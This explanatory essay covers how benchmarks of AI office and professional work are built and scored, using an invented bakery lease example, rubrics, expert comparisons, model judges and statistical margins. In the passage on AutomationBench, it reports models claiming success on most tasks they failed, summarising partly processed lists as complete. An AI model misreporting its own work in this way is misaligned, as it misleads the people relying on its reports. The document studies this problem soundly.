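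Multiple-choice questions can also test some kinds of judgement. One of NBME's examples describes a man whose limbs have grown weaker over four days, after a recent respiratory infection. He has no tendon reflexes, but his sense of touch is normal. The candidate must choose the most likely of five diagnoses. Experts would agree that it is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves, although none of the other four is impossible.

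ORQA's pipeline could hardly produce this question, because no short passage states the answer. The answer key depends on agreement between experts. A benchmark for office jobs could use the same approach. For example, a question could describe a client's accounts and ask which problem an accountant should investigate first. Several accountants would answer independently, and the benchmark's makers would keep only the questions on which the accountants agreed. This would cost more than extracting passages from documents, and it would remove the cases on which good accountants differ, which may be where judgement matters most.

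Even a well-written case gives the test-taker most of the relevant facts. In NBME's example, the test-taker doesn't have to decide to test the man's reflexes, because the stem already includes the result. In practice, lawyers and accountants often have to find out what the problem is before they can solve it, sometimes from a client who is embarrassed or has misunderstood the question.

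## How can work with no single right answer be scored?

Two good lawyers can write different memos for the same client and both be right. No answer key can list every acceptable memo, so benchmark makers score this kind of work in other ways. Experts can say which of two memos is better, a person or a model can mark a memo against a rubric, or a program can check the parts that do have one right answer.

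An invented test item shows how these methods differ. In May 2026, a bakery rents a shop for $4,000 a month under a lease that runs until 30 June 2029. The owner wants to leave two years early and asks a lawyer whether that is possible and what it would cost.

The lawyer has the lease, an amendment, the rent account and some emails. Under the lease, the bakery can leave on 30 June 2027 if it sends notice by courier six months ahead, pays a fee of three months' rent and has no unpaid bills on that date. The amendment lengthens the notice period to nine months. The bakery is also refusing to pay a $1,200 maintenance charge that the owner considers wrong.

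A good memo tells the owner that the landlord must receive notice by 30 September 2026 and that the fee is $12,000. A lawyer who overlooks the amendment will give a deadline in December, and the bakery could then owe another $96,000 in rent. The deadline and the fee each have one right answer, but a lawyer can handle the disputed charge in more than one way. One lawyer might tell the owner to pay it now and try to recover the money later. Another might ask the landlord to confirm in writing that the dispute won't affect the bakery's right to leave.

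### Pairwise comparison

GDPval bases its tasks on work that professionals have done. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts with 14 years of experience on average and accepted fewer than a tenth of the applicants. Each expert turns a piece of past work into a request, often with files attached, and a finished deliverable. The average task takes an experienced professional about seven hours.

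Each item gets at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checks that it follows the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation judges whether the item is typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer works with the author until the item is good enough. OpenAI's models also flag possible problems, such as a request that would take only five minutes, but the author decides what to change.

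For the lease item, the author would supply the memo a lawyer wrote for the client. Another lawyer would read that memo and a model's memo without knowing which is which, choose the better one or call a tie, and explain the choice. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three deliverables from each model for each of the 220 public items and had three experts grade each one. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each takes over an hour on average, so the total is roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

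This method lets the grader give credit for things nobody listed in advance. A memo could win with either way of handling the disputed charge, or by noticing a problem the author had missed. The grader can also consider whether a bakery owner would understand the memo.

But a loss doesn't show how bad the losing memo was. A memo with the wrong deadline and a memo with clumsy sentences each count as one loss in the headline score. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert judged the model's deliverable better than the human's.

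Appearance also affects the result. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs originally contained stray black squares. After Patwardhan and colleagues instructed the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Better formatting may not explain the whole gain, because the instructions also told the model to check for correctness, but it presumably knew no more about law or accounting than before. The experts had good reason to mark the squares down, since clients care about them, so the win rate measures presentation as well as professional reasoning.

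The graders may also have guessed who wrote what. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but did not change the text.

### How often the experts agree

Because expert grading is so slow, Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model judge to make the same comparisons. To find out how well it matches the experts, they give each verdict a score: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For each comparison,

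agreement = 1 − |H − A|

where H is the expert's score and A is the automatic grader's. To compare two experts, the second expert's score takes the place of A. If one lawyer prefers the model's memo and another calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5. If they prefer different memos, it is 0.

On average, agreement was 71% between two experts and 66% between an expert and the automatic grader. These figures sound fairly high, but graders who guessed would also agree quite often. Suppose that two graders ignore the memos and each say at random that the model wins 40% of the time, ties 20% and loses 40%:

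| The two verdicts | Probability | Agreement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| A tie and a win or loss | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| A win and a loss | 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

With this split of wins, ties and losses, agreement by chance would average 52%. The experts are 19 points above chance, out of a possible 48, and the automatic grader is 14 points above. The grader therefore achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, a larger shortfall than the five-point gap suggests. A grader that called every comparison a tie would reach 60%, because it would earn half credit for every win and loss.

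The chance level also depends on the model. For a weak model that wins 10% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 80%, graders assigning those results at random would agree 75% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the less capable models and attribute it to their work being easier to tell from a human's. Some of the increase would probably appear even if their work were no easier to distinguish.

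Experts can disagree without either being wrong. Two lawyers, for example, may reasonably value caution and brevity differently. A win rate averages many verdicts, so random differences largely cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, but a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for longer memos, still affects the result.

### Writing a rubric

A rubric divides the judgement of a response into many small criteria. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes Mercor's APEX benchmark of 400 items from investment banking, consulting, law and primary care. Its experts write each criterion as an objective, specific and self-contained statement about the response. For example, a marker could check "Advises the owner to pay the $1,200 charge before 30 June 2027" just by looking for that advice, whereas "Gives sensible advice about the maintenance charge"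 would be too vague.

Items have about 15 criteria on average, or 14 in law, and the score is the share that the response meets. In one published item, an investment firm is considering buying a European wholesaler of heating and cooling equipment. One criterion requires the response to give the investors' net annual return as 29.79%, and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%.

That figure is correct only under certain assumptions, so the request specifies how to divide the profits, when the sale happens and what to round. An analyst at a real firm might have to decide some of these things first. Making the criteria more exact means the author has to make more of the analyst's decisions in the request.

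APEX counts every criterion equally. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, a benchmark from the chip company Nvidia, have experts assign weights: 4 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one, 2 for a minor one and 1 for an extra. A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all of them. A short rubric for the lease memo could look like this:

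| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the landlord must receive notice by 30 September 2026 | 4 |
| States that the amendment changed the notice period to nine months | 3 |
| States that the fee for leaving is $12,000 | 3 |
| Advises paying the disputed charge now and trying to recover it later | 3 |
| States that the notice must go by courier | 2 |
| Answers the owner's question in the opening paragraph | 1 |

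A memo that met all but the last two would score 13 out of 16, or 81%.

Rubrics vary a lot in length. Those in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), another Mercor benchmark, include only what a response must contain for the work to be complete. They have about four criteria per item, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. By contrast, MKA, a benchmark mentioned in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), has 14,284 weighted criteria for 200 items, or about 71 each.

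Rubrics take a lot of work to write. Each ProfBench item has 15 to 60 criteria and took an expert 10 to 20 hours, including marking three sample responses. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria.

Markers agree much more when they judge work against separate criteria. When Wang and colleagues had two more experts repeat part of the ProfBench marking, agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GDPval's 71% would be about 0.40 on a similar scale, if a 40–20–40 split is about right. However, the ProfBench experts were answering an easier question, because they had to judge whether a response met each criterion, not whether the criteria together described good work.

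### Good answers that the rubric misses

Under the lease rubric, a lawyer's memo that advised getting written confirmation from the landlord would lose three points, although its advice may be just as good.

The author could broaden the criterion to "Advises a step that would keep the disputed charge from blocking the bakery's right to leave". Both memos would then pass, but the marker would have to know whether each step would work legally. A broad criterion is fairer to good but unexpected answers, which a narrow one may reject, but it is harder to mark because it requires the professional judgement that the rubric was meant to avoid.

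Researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had both problems in an early test of scientific instructions. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe an item about genetically modifying a petunia. They warn that the model judge gives a low score to any valid approach missing from the rubric, and that experts need a long time to list every approach.

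The judge's scores were also too high. Experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of a small sample of solutions that it had rated workable, usually because it had accepted a generic description where the rubric required the name of the piece of DNA that would carry the new gene. That judge is now old, but rubric writers still have to decide whether such a name matters to the experiment or is only a detail they happened to have in mind.

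A rubric can also leave out part of the request or contradict it. Hua and colleagues examined a GDPval item that asks for a form to assess the risks of federal grant applicants. The public rubric has 54 points, but none of them checks that the form works for every type of applicant. The rubric also expects a yes-or-no question on every topic, so a response could lose marks for following the request, which makes an exception for conflicts of interest.

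Even a criterion that matches the request can dominate the score. In one ShellBench item, an AI assistant has to find a restaurant that suits a whole group and name the files that support the choice. Koc and colleagues report that 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files, and they received the same mark as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant. A lawyer might well consider missing sources a serious fault, but someone choosing a restaurant would probably forgive them.

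Having someone other than an item's author complete the task can reveal problems with the item. Vidgen and colleagues had experts complete 96 of the 480 APEX-Agents items from scratch and found a minor problem with the request, rubric or other data in 10% of them. A second lawyer who attempted the lease item might have suggested the landlord's confirmation, and the author could have added it before any model took the test.

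Most of the lease criteria also give credit for including something, so a memo can gain points by covering more. In ProfBench this effect was small. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more, its responses became 32% longer but its score rose by only 1.1 points. A setting that made responses 31% shorter lowered the score by 3 points. Padding a memo with irrelevant law wouldn't raise its score much under such a rubric, but it might not lower it either.

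### Checking the result with a program

Some benchmarks don't use a marker. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), from the automation company Zapier, tests models in simulated versions of 47 business applications, including email, calendars and customer databases. It has 600 public items from sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and at least as many private ones. When the model stops, a program checks whether the right data ended up in the right places, regardless of how the model got it there.

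Each item must require the model to change something in the applications, record any judgement it makes as data, and finish the work from a single instruction. A fixed rule must be enough to determine whether the change is correct, and success can't depend on the quality of free-form text.

In one published item, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The model has to look up in a policy which one takes priority, add a fixed label to the other's title, and post a summary containing both ID numbers. Because the grading relies on exact text and structure, the summary would presumably pass if it contained both numbers and fail if it didn't, no matter how clear it was.

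The lease item would need considerable changes to fit. The request might tell the model to enter the last date for notice in the firm's calendar, record the fee and set the status of the case to "early exit available". A program could then run checks like those in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on business software. Such a program can look for a record in a database, test whether a number is within a permitted range, confirm that a file exists or search a message for a phrase. These checks could confirm the date of 30 September 2026, but not whether the advice about the maintenance charge was sensible.

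A scoring program can check the records themselves, so it can catch failures that a person might miss by reading only the model's own account of its work. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of the items it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. A common mistake was to process only some of the emails or sales contacts on a list and then write a summary as if the whole list were done.

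AutomationBench's checks can still have gaps. A model that emailed everyone in the company would pass a check that the right person was emailed, so Shepard and Salimans added checks for things that must not happen. In the lease item, such a check could confirm that the model hadn't written to the landlord without the client's permission. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a new AI model, mentions that a later version of AutomationBench also removes credit that a model could earn by doing nothing.

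A gap is often easy to close once someone finds it. Hua and colleagues added a single comparison with the original file to the software item that had accepted altered user records. The correct program still passed, and the altered versions failed.

A simpler option is to check only a final answer. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions, each with one unambiguous answer, about almost a century of US Treasury bulletins. The paper criticises GDPval for relying on expert graders and for supplying the few files that each item needs. In *OfficeQA Pro*, a model must find the right tables among 89,000 pages, so in this respect a benchmark with a simple answer can be closer to office work than one that asks for a whole report.

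Someone still has to decide how close a number must be to count as correct. *SkillSmith* (2026), which uses the questions to improve AI agents, accepts only exact numbers in its main results, but during training it gives a score of 0.6 to an answer that is off by between 0.1% and 1%.

Memorised answers would also earn full marks, but so far they seem to be a small problem in OfficeQA Pro. Without the bulletins or a web search, the leading models of March 2026 answered less than 5% of the questions correctly. A lease version of this test could hide the amendment among hundreds of files and ask only for the last date the landlord can receive notice. It would test careful reading well, but it wouldn't require the model to give any advice.

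### How far model judges can be trusted

Most rubrics are too long for people to mark every response, so benchmark makers use models as judges. A judge may favour its own responses or those of related models. GDPval's automatic grader is based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed less closely with the experts on responses from capable OpenAI models. Removing model names may not prevent such favouritism, because a judge could still favour a style similar to its own.

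Wang and colleagues measured this kind of bias in ProfBench. Experts had marked responses from OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 4 on every criterion. For each of the three, the researchers calculated how much higher or lower the judge's average mark was than the experts'. The bias index is the largest of the three differences minus the smallest, in percentage points:

| Judge | Marks for o3 | Marks for R1 | Marks for Grok 4 | Bias index |
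|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | +1.0 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 scored all three too high, but by about the same amount, so this would hardly change their ranking. GPT-5 was more accurate overall but slightly favoured o3, another OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 nano marked o3 down by 14.5 points, so a biased judge doesn't always favour its own company's models. These judges are all from 2025, but the index is just as useful for newer ones.

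More recent evidence on judges' accuracy is mostly good for narrow criteria. APEX-Agents, which includes contract review according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), uses Gemini 3 Flash as its judge. The judge sees the request, the response and any changes to files, but not the model's steps. Vidgen and colleagues compared its marks with experts' marks on 747 criteria, and 98.5% matched. Because Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models tested, they checked how it marked its own work and found one undeserved pass among 84 criteria. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest bias.

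In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol judges criteria for everyday requests. Koc and colleagues found that it agreed with human markers on 89.9% of 278 criteria. A judge that failed everything in the APEX-Agents sample would have been right 72% of the time, and one that passed everything in the ShellBench sample would have been right 73% of the time. These rates are nearly equal, so guesswork doesn't explain the difference in agreement between the two benchmarks.

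The criteria themselves are a more likely explanation. Of the 480 APEX-Agents items, 422 require only a message, which in investment banking is often a single figure. Checking whether a message contains the right figure is easier than judging whether an assistant handled private information properly. Human markers agreed with the ShellBench judge in only 10 of the 17 cases where it marked a safety criterion as failed.

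A judge can also give different verdicts on the same work. Koc and colleagues had one mark 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six of them received both a pass and a fail. This inconsistency matters most when the models' scores are close. The top three models in ShellBench scored within 1.1 percentage points of each other, and one of them was the judge. In that situation, a benchmark maker could have a judge from another company mark the same responses and see whether the ranking changes.

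### Four memos about one lease

The three methods would treat some memos very differently. Here is how they might mark four versions, with the rubric above and a program that checks only the deadline:

| Memo | Expert comparison | Rubric | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | Depends on the other memo | 16 of 16 | Pass |
| Polished, but misses the amendment | Loses if the expert notices | 9 of 16 | Fail |
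| Correct, but recommends written confirmation | Could win | 13 of 16 | Pass |
| Correct, but cites a court case that doesn't exist | Loses if the expert looks it up | 16 of 16 | Pass |

The second memo is by far the most expensive for the client, yet it earns 56% of the points. The author could make the deadline a critical check, so that a memo that fails it scores zero overall. *SkillSmith* applies a rule like this to another benchmark. The invented court case needs its own criterion, which an author might think of only after seeing a model invent a case.

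The program is the most objective of the three, because anyone who runs it on the same memo will get the same result, but it checks only one sentence. A rubric covers more of the memo, and markers can agree on about 90% to 98% of the criteria when these are narrow enough. Choosing the criteria still involves much subjective judgment, though, which is harder to see in the final score. Expert comparison covers the whole memo, including qualities that nobody listed, but two lawyers may well choose different winners.

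Expert comparison isn't fully realistic either. GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversation, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. Its requests also normally explain everything the model needs to know, whereas a real bakery owner might not mention the amendment, or might have forgotten signing it. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut an early set of requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

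A benchmark maker can combine methods. A program could check the date and the fee for every model, a model judge could mark the rest of the rubric, and lawyers could compare a small sample of the memos. If the lawyers often preferred memos with low rubric scores, their written reasons would show which criteria to change.

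## How many questions are needed, and how are the scores combined?

A model that can answer half of all reasonable questions about bookkeeping might get four right in one set of five and one right in another. This variation, called sampling error, is large in most occupational benchmarks because their makers spread a few hundred questions over dozens of occupations.

### Margins of error

Suppose that the makers pick n questions at random from all those they could have asked, and that p is the share of that larger pool the model would answer correctly. In about 95 of 100 such tests, the score will fall within this distance of p:

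margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At a true score of 50%, five questions give 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 5) = 0.44, or 44 percentage points either way.

| Questions per occupation | Margin at a true score of 50% | Total for 44 occupations | Total for 923 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±44 points | 220 | 4,615 |
| 30 | ±18 points | 1,320 | 27,690 |
| 96 | ±10 points | 4,224 | 88,608 |
| 385 | ±5 points | 16,940 | 355,355 |

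Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. With five questions per occupation, as in GDPval's public set, a model whose true score is 50% has a 37.5% chance of scoring either at most 20% or at least 80%.

A test needs fewer questions when the true score is far from 50%. If the true score is 90%, 35 questions are enough to estimate it to within ±10 points. But the test's makers don't know the true score when they plan the test, so 96 questions is the safer choice.

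Leaving out the mostly manual job families doesn't reduce the number of questions much, because the other 541 occupations would still need about 52,000. A program could perhaps write that many multiple-choice questions, but if each item were a deliverable with a rubric that took an expert ten hours to write, one person would need about 250 years.

The margin also covers only chance differences in which questions are drawn. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used a large set of user-rated AI responses and deliberately sampled the rejected ones about twice as often as the rest. The resulting error didn't go away as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Similarly, adding a hundred questions from workplace-safety documents would narrow the margin for an occupation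 without making the questions more typical of the job.

### Zero out of four

GPT-5.4 answered 60.3% of ORQA's questions correctly but none of the four for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. The formula above gives this 0% score a margin of zero, because p × (1 − p) is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual error bars shrink to zero whenever a model gets every question right or every question wrong, which can happen on small tests.

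An exact 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is the true score p at which the chance of four wrong answers in a row, (1 − p)⁴, is 0.025. That limit is 60%, almost exactly GPT-5.4's overall score. Bowyer and colleagues find the exact method too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one, which put the limit at 49% and 52%. By all three methods, GPT-5.4 could still be able to answer correctly about half of the questions ORQA might have included about actuaries.

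With many occupations, some will also score zero by luck. If GPT-5.4 had a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, it would still score zero in 2.6% of the occupations with four questions and 6.4% of those with three. That is about three to six in a hundred such occupations. Krishnan and colleagues name actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens as occupations with a score of zero. High scores are just as uncertain. GPT-5.4's 100% for financial managers is based on three questions and is compatible with a true score as low as 29%.

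Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B also scored 0% for actuaries. All four models answered the same four questions, so their combined results are weaker evidence than results on 16 different questions would be. They do suggest that the questions are unusually obscure or that some of the answer keys are wrong, and an actuary could find out which in a few minutes. Krishnan and colleagues describe the scores for occupations with few questions as exploratory.

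### Repeated runs and similar questions

Krishnan and colleagues ran every question three times, so GPT-5.4 gave 12 answers to four questions about actuaries. If those were 12 separate questions, zero correct would put the upper limit on its accuracy at 26% instead of 60%. But repeated runs add less information than new questions, because a model that misses a rule on the first run usually misses it on the third.

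A formula from survey research shows how little the repeats add:

effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.9, the 12 answers count as only 12 ÷ 2.8, or about 4.3, questions. GDPval has the same limitation. With nine comparisons per item, each occupation in the public set has 45 comparisons for each model, but they cover only five items.

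Repeated runs are more useful when a model's answers vary, and they show an employer how consistent the model is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a sensible compromise in which the tester stops repeating questions that get consistent answers and uses the remaining runs on the others.

Different questions can also resemble each other. Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects scores on a mathematics benchmark that contains many variants of each problem. The score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of 100 questions to the next when each question came from a different problem, and by 9.2 points when the questions were ten variants each of ten problems.

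Questions about one occupation often come from the same few publishers, so Krishnan and colleagues estimate the error in ORQA's score by resampling whole occupations. A program draws 116 occupations at random from the 116 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes every question for each one drawn, calculates the score for this new set, and repeats the process many times. The spread of these scores is the estimated error. Resampling single questions would usually make the error look too small, because it would treat ten similar questions about one job as ten independent pieces of evidence.

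This works for ORQA's overall score but not for small parts of it. Qiu found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time when they were made by resampling ten problems. On a programming benchmark, intervals made by resampling two software projects contained the true score 53% of the time, and those made from one project never did. ORQA has only three legal occupations, so we would learn little about legal work in general by resampling them, and resampling can't be used for a single occupation, such as actuaries.

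Messing found that published error estimates in typical evaluations of language models were 40–60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

With a fixed budget, a benchmark maker has to choose between covering more occupations and asking more questions about each. ORQA's 480 questions could have covered five occupations with 96 questions each. That would support claims about those five occupations, but the resulting ranking of models might not hold for others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably tests of AI agents rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading the same number of items over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Within a single benchmark, even an unlimited number of similar items would have added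 at most about 0.10, because the rankings also depended on the software the models used to act, and each benchmark had tried only two or three such programs.

### Borrowing from related occupations

A benchmark maker who can't afford 96 questions per occupation can combine an occupation's own score with what related occupations suggest:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × expected score

w = V ÷ (V + S)

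V is the variance of true scores among the related occupations, and S is the variance that sampling error adds to the occupation's own score. With few questions, S is large, so w is small and the estimate moves towards the expected score.

Suppose that a model averages 50% in occupations related to actuaries, and that their true scores typically differ from this average by 20 points. V is then 0.2², or 0.04. With four questions, S is about 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625, which gives a w of 0.39. The estimate for actuaries becomes about 30% instead of 0%. If the model had got 30 questions wrong, w would be 0.83 and the estimate 9%. (The 0.25 comes from a true score of 50%. Using the observed 0% would make S zero, and the formula would then trust the four questions completely.)

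*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that estimates of this type were more precise than plain averages in most of its tests, but the gain depends on how good the expected score is. Kawano and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Plain averages were off by 8.2 points, and pulling them towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and grouped the task types by benchmark. Doubling the number of questions would have reduced the error by about as much.

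The SOC already provides such groups for occupations, but a new benchmark has no results from earlier models, so its makers would have to collect some. If a model really is terrible at actuarial work, borrowing hides part of the problem, so the makers should publish the original score and the number of questions next to the estimate.

### Item response theory

The formulas so far treat all questions alike. Item response theory, which exam boards have long used, gives each question its own properties. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

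P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the ability of the test-taker, in this case an AI model. The two parameters belong to the question. Its difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, so a model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises as ability passes that point.

Take two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 and a question with a difficulty of 0. If the question's discrimination, a, is 1, their chances of answering correctly are 38% and 62%, so either could easily get it right. If a is 3, the chances are 18% and 82%, and their answers are much stronger evidence of which model is better. A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and values of a together from a record of which models answered which questions correctly.

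The amount a question reveals about a model is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is greatest when a is high and P is one half. A tester can therefore choose each question based on the answers so far, giving harder questions to a model that does well. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), this method tracked models during training more steadily on MMLU than random selection did, with a fiftieth of the questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) recovered a model's score on several safety benchmarks with only about ten questions.

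These savings apply only to running a benchmark. Somebody must first write a large set of questions and test many models on all of them. Hofmann and colleagues used the results of 102 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192, but their first estimates were still unstable. When they split the models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating questions in one half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that ruled out extreme values raised this to 68%. ORQA's 15 models are far too few for this kind of estimate.

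The method is more promising for deliverables that experts grade, because that grading is slow. It also helps find bad questions. Hofmann and colleagues noticed that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. The method can also help link old and new versions of a benchmark, because models that answered different questions can share one scale.

The two-parameter formula can't describe one model that is better at law and another that is better at accounting. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, it gives a model with higher ability a higher predicted chance of success on every question. Benchmark makers could estimate a separate ability for each field, but then each field would need enough questions for its own estimate. They also shouldn't judge a shortened test only by its overall score. *Coresets Before Score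 Sets* (2026) warns that errors can cancel, so a test that rates a model ten points too high in law and ten too low in accounting can still get the total right.

### What occupation scores add

A single ability score would be enough if one model were better at everything. ORQA's results for the strongest models come close to this. The correlation of 0.94 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, together with their total scores, implies that they were both right or both wrong on about 466 of the 480 questions. Opus alone was right on about 12, and GPT-5.4 alone on about 2.

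Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If each model answered a separate set of 480 questions, Opus's lead of 2.1 points would have a margin of error of about 6 points. When both answer the same questions, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, or somewhat more after allowing for similar questions within occupations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason.

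But it also means that ORQA gives an employer almost no basis for choosing one of these models for lawyers and the other for nurses, since they can differ by a whole question in at most 14 of the 116 occupations. Occupation scores are more useful for comparing strong models with weak ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 33.9% overall, answered none of the questions for financial managers correctly but matched the leading models on those for industrial engineers and environmental economists. A company that needed knowledge from only those last two occupations might save money with the smaller model, though three or four questions are weak evidence for that decision.

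Occupation scores might also show where all models are weak, even if they don't help to choose between models, but the evidence for this is mixed. Krishnan and colleagues compared ORQA with GDPval and found that the five models tested on both ranked in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90). The results for individual occupations matched much less closely. Models averaged only 42.2% on ORQA's questions for lawyers, although lawyers were among the occupations where models did best on GDPval. For nurse practitioners, models averaged 82.8% on ORQA but did poorly on GDPval. Both results could be right, because recalling a rule, as in ORQA, and writing a document, as in GDPval, are different skills. However, ORQA has only six questions for lawyers and four for nurse practitioners.

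Exam boards have the same problem when they report a separate score for each part of an exam. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, conclude that such a part needs enough questions and must measure something sufficiently different from the others. They found that several exams in actual use reported part scores that didn't meet this standard. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) gives a rule of thumb from simulated exams:

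value = 1.15 + 0.51 × r₁ − 0.67 × r₂

The first quantity, r₁, is the reliability of the part's score. The second, r₂, is that score's correlation with the rest of the exam across test-takers, corrected for sampling error. A value above 1 means the part adds something to the total.

Suppose four legal questions have a reliability of 0.5 and a corrected correlation of 0.8 with the rest of a benchmark. The value would be 0.87, so the total score would predict a model's true legal ability better than the legal score itself. With 30 similar questions, the reliability would rise to about 0.88 and the value to 1.06. But if the correlation were 0.95, even 30 questions would give a value of only 0.96.

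ORQA's 0.94 isn't r₂, because it compares two models across questions instead of two groups of questions across models. Calculating r₂ well would take many more than 15 models. Some indirect evidence suggests that r₂ might be high. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used the scores of 5,452 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, among other results, to show how a tester could run a few benchmarks and predict scores on the others. But on the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, one ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Benchmark makers should therefore test whether occupation scores add any information before publishing a hundred of them.

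### Weighting the occupations

The overall score also depends on how much each occupation counts. In this example, the wage bills are real but the results are invented:

| Occupation | Wage bill | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | $323.1 billion | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Property managers | $24.5 billion | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Editors | $8.2 billion | 1 of 4 | 25% |

If every question counts equally, the model scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. If every occupation counts equally, it scores 52%. If occupations are weighted by wage bill, it scores 77%, because nurses' wages make up 91% of the total.

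Weighting every question equally is simplest but gives extra influence to the occupations with the most questions. Weighting every occupation equally suits someone who wants to know how a model does in a typical profession. Weighting occupations by total wages suits an economist interested in the money at stake, while a union might prefer to weight them by number of workers. A hospital would do best to weight occupations by its own mix of staff.

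On ORQA, weighting by wage bill raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 62.4% to 66.8%, GPT-5.4's from 60.3% to 64.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 58.7% to 63.4%, but their order stayed the same. We would expect this when strong models succeed and fail on the same questions, because changing the weights then moves their scores together. Krishnan and colleagues also weighted a separate set of questions from online forums by employment, average pay and wage bill, and the order of all 15 models never changed. Weighting therefore matters less for choosing a model than for measuring how good it is.

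The increase doesn't mean that models are more accurate on questions about better-paid jobs. Across ORQA's occupations, the correlation between average pay and accuracy was only 0.22, and it disappeared when occupations were weighted by number of workers.

Unequal weights also increase sampling error. One divided by the sum of the squared weights gives the number of equally weighted occupations that would have about the same sampling error. In the example, that number is 1.2 instead of three, so the 77% depends almost entirely on the ten nursing questions. A benchmark maker who plans to weight by wage bill should write more questions for the occupations with the most weight.

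### Partial credit and full passes

When a deliverable is graded on a rubric, the scores for its many criteria also have to be combined. APEX-Accounting reports the share of criteria that a model meets, while APEX-Agents counts a response as passing only if it meets all of them. Suppose a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average partial-credit score is 90% however long the rubric is, but with ten criteria it meets all of them only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

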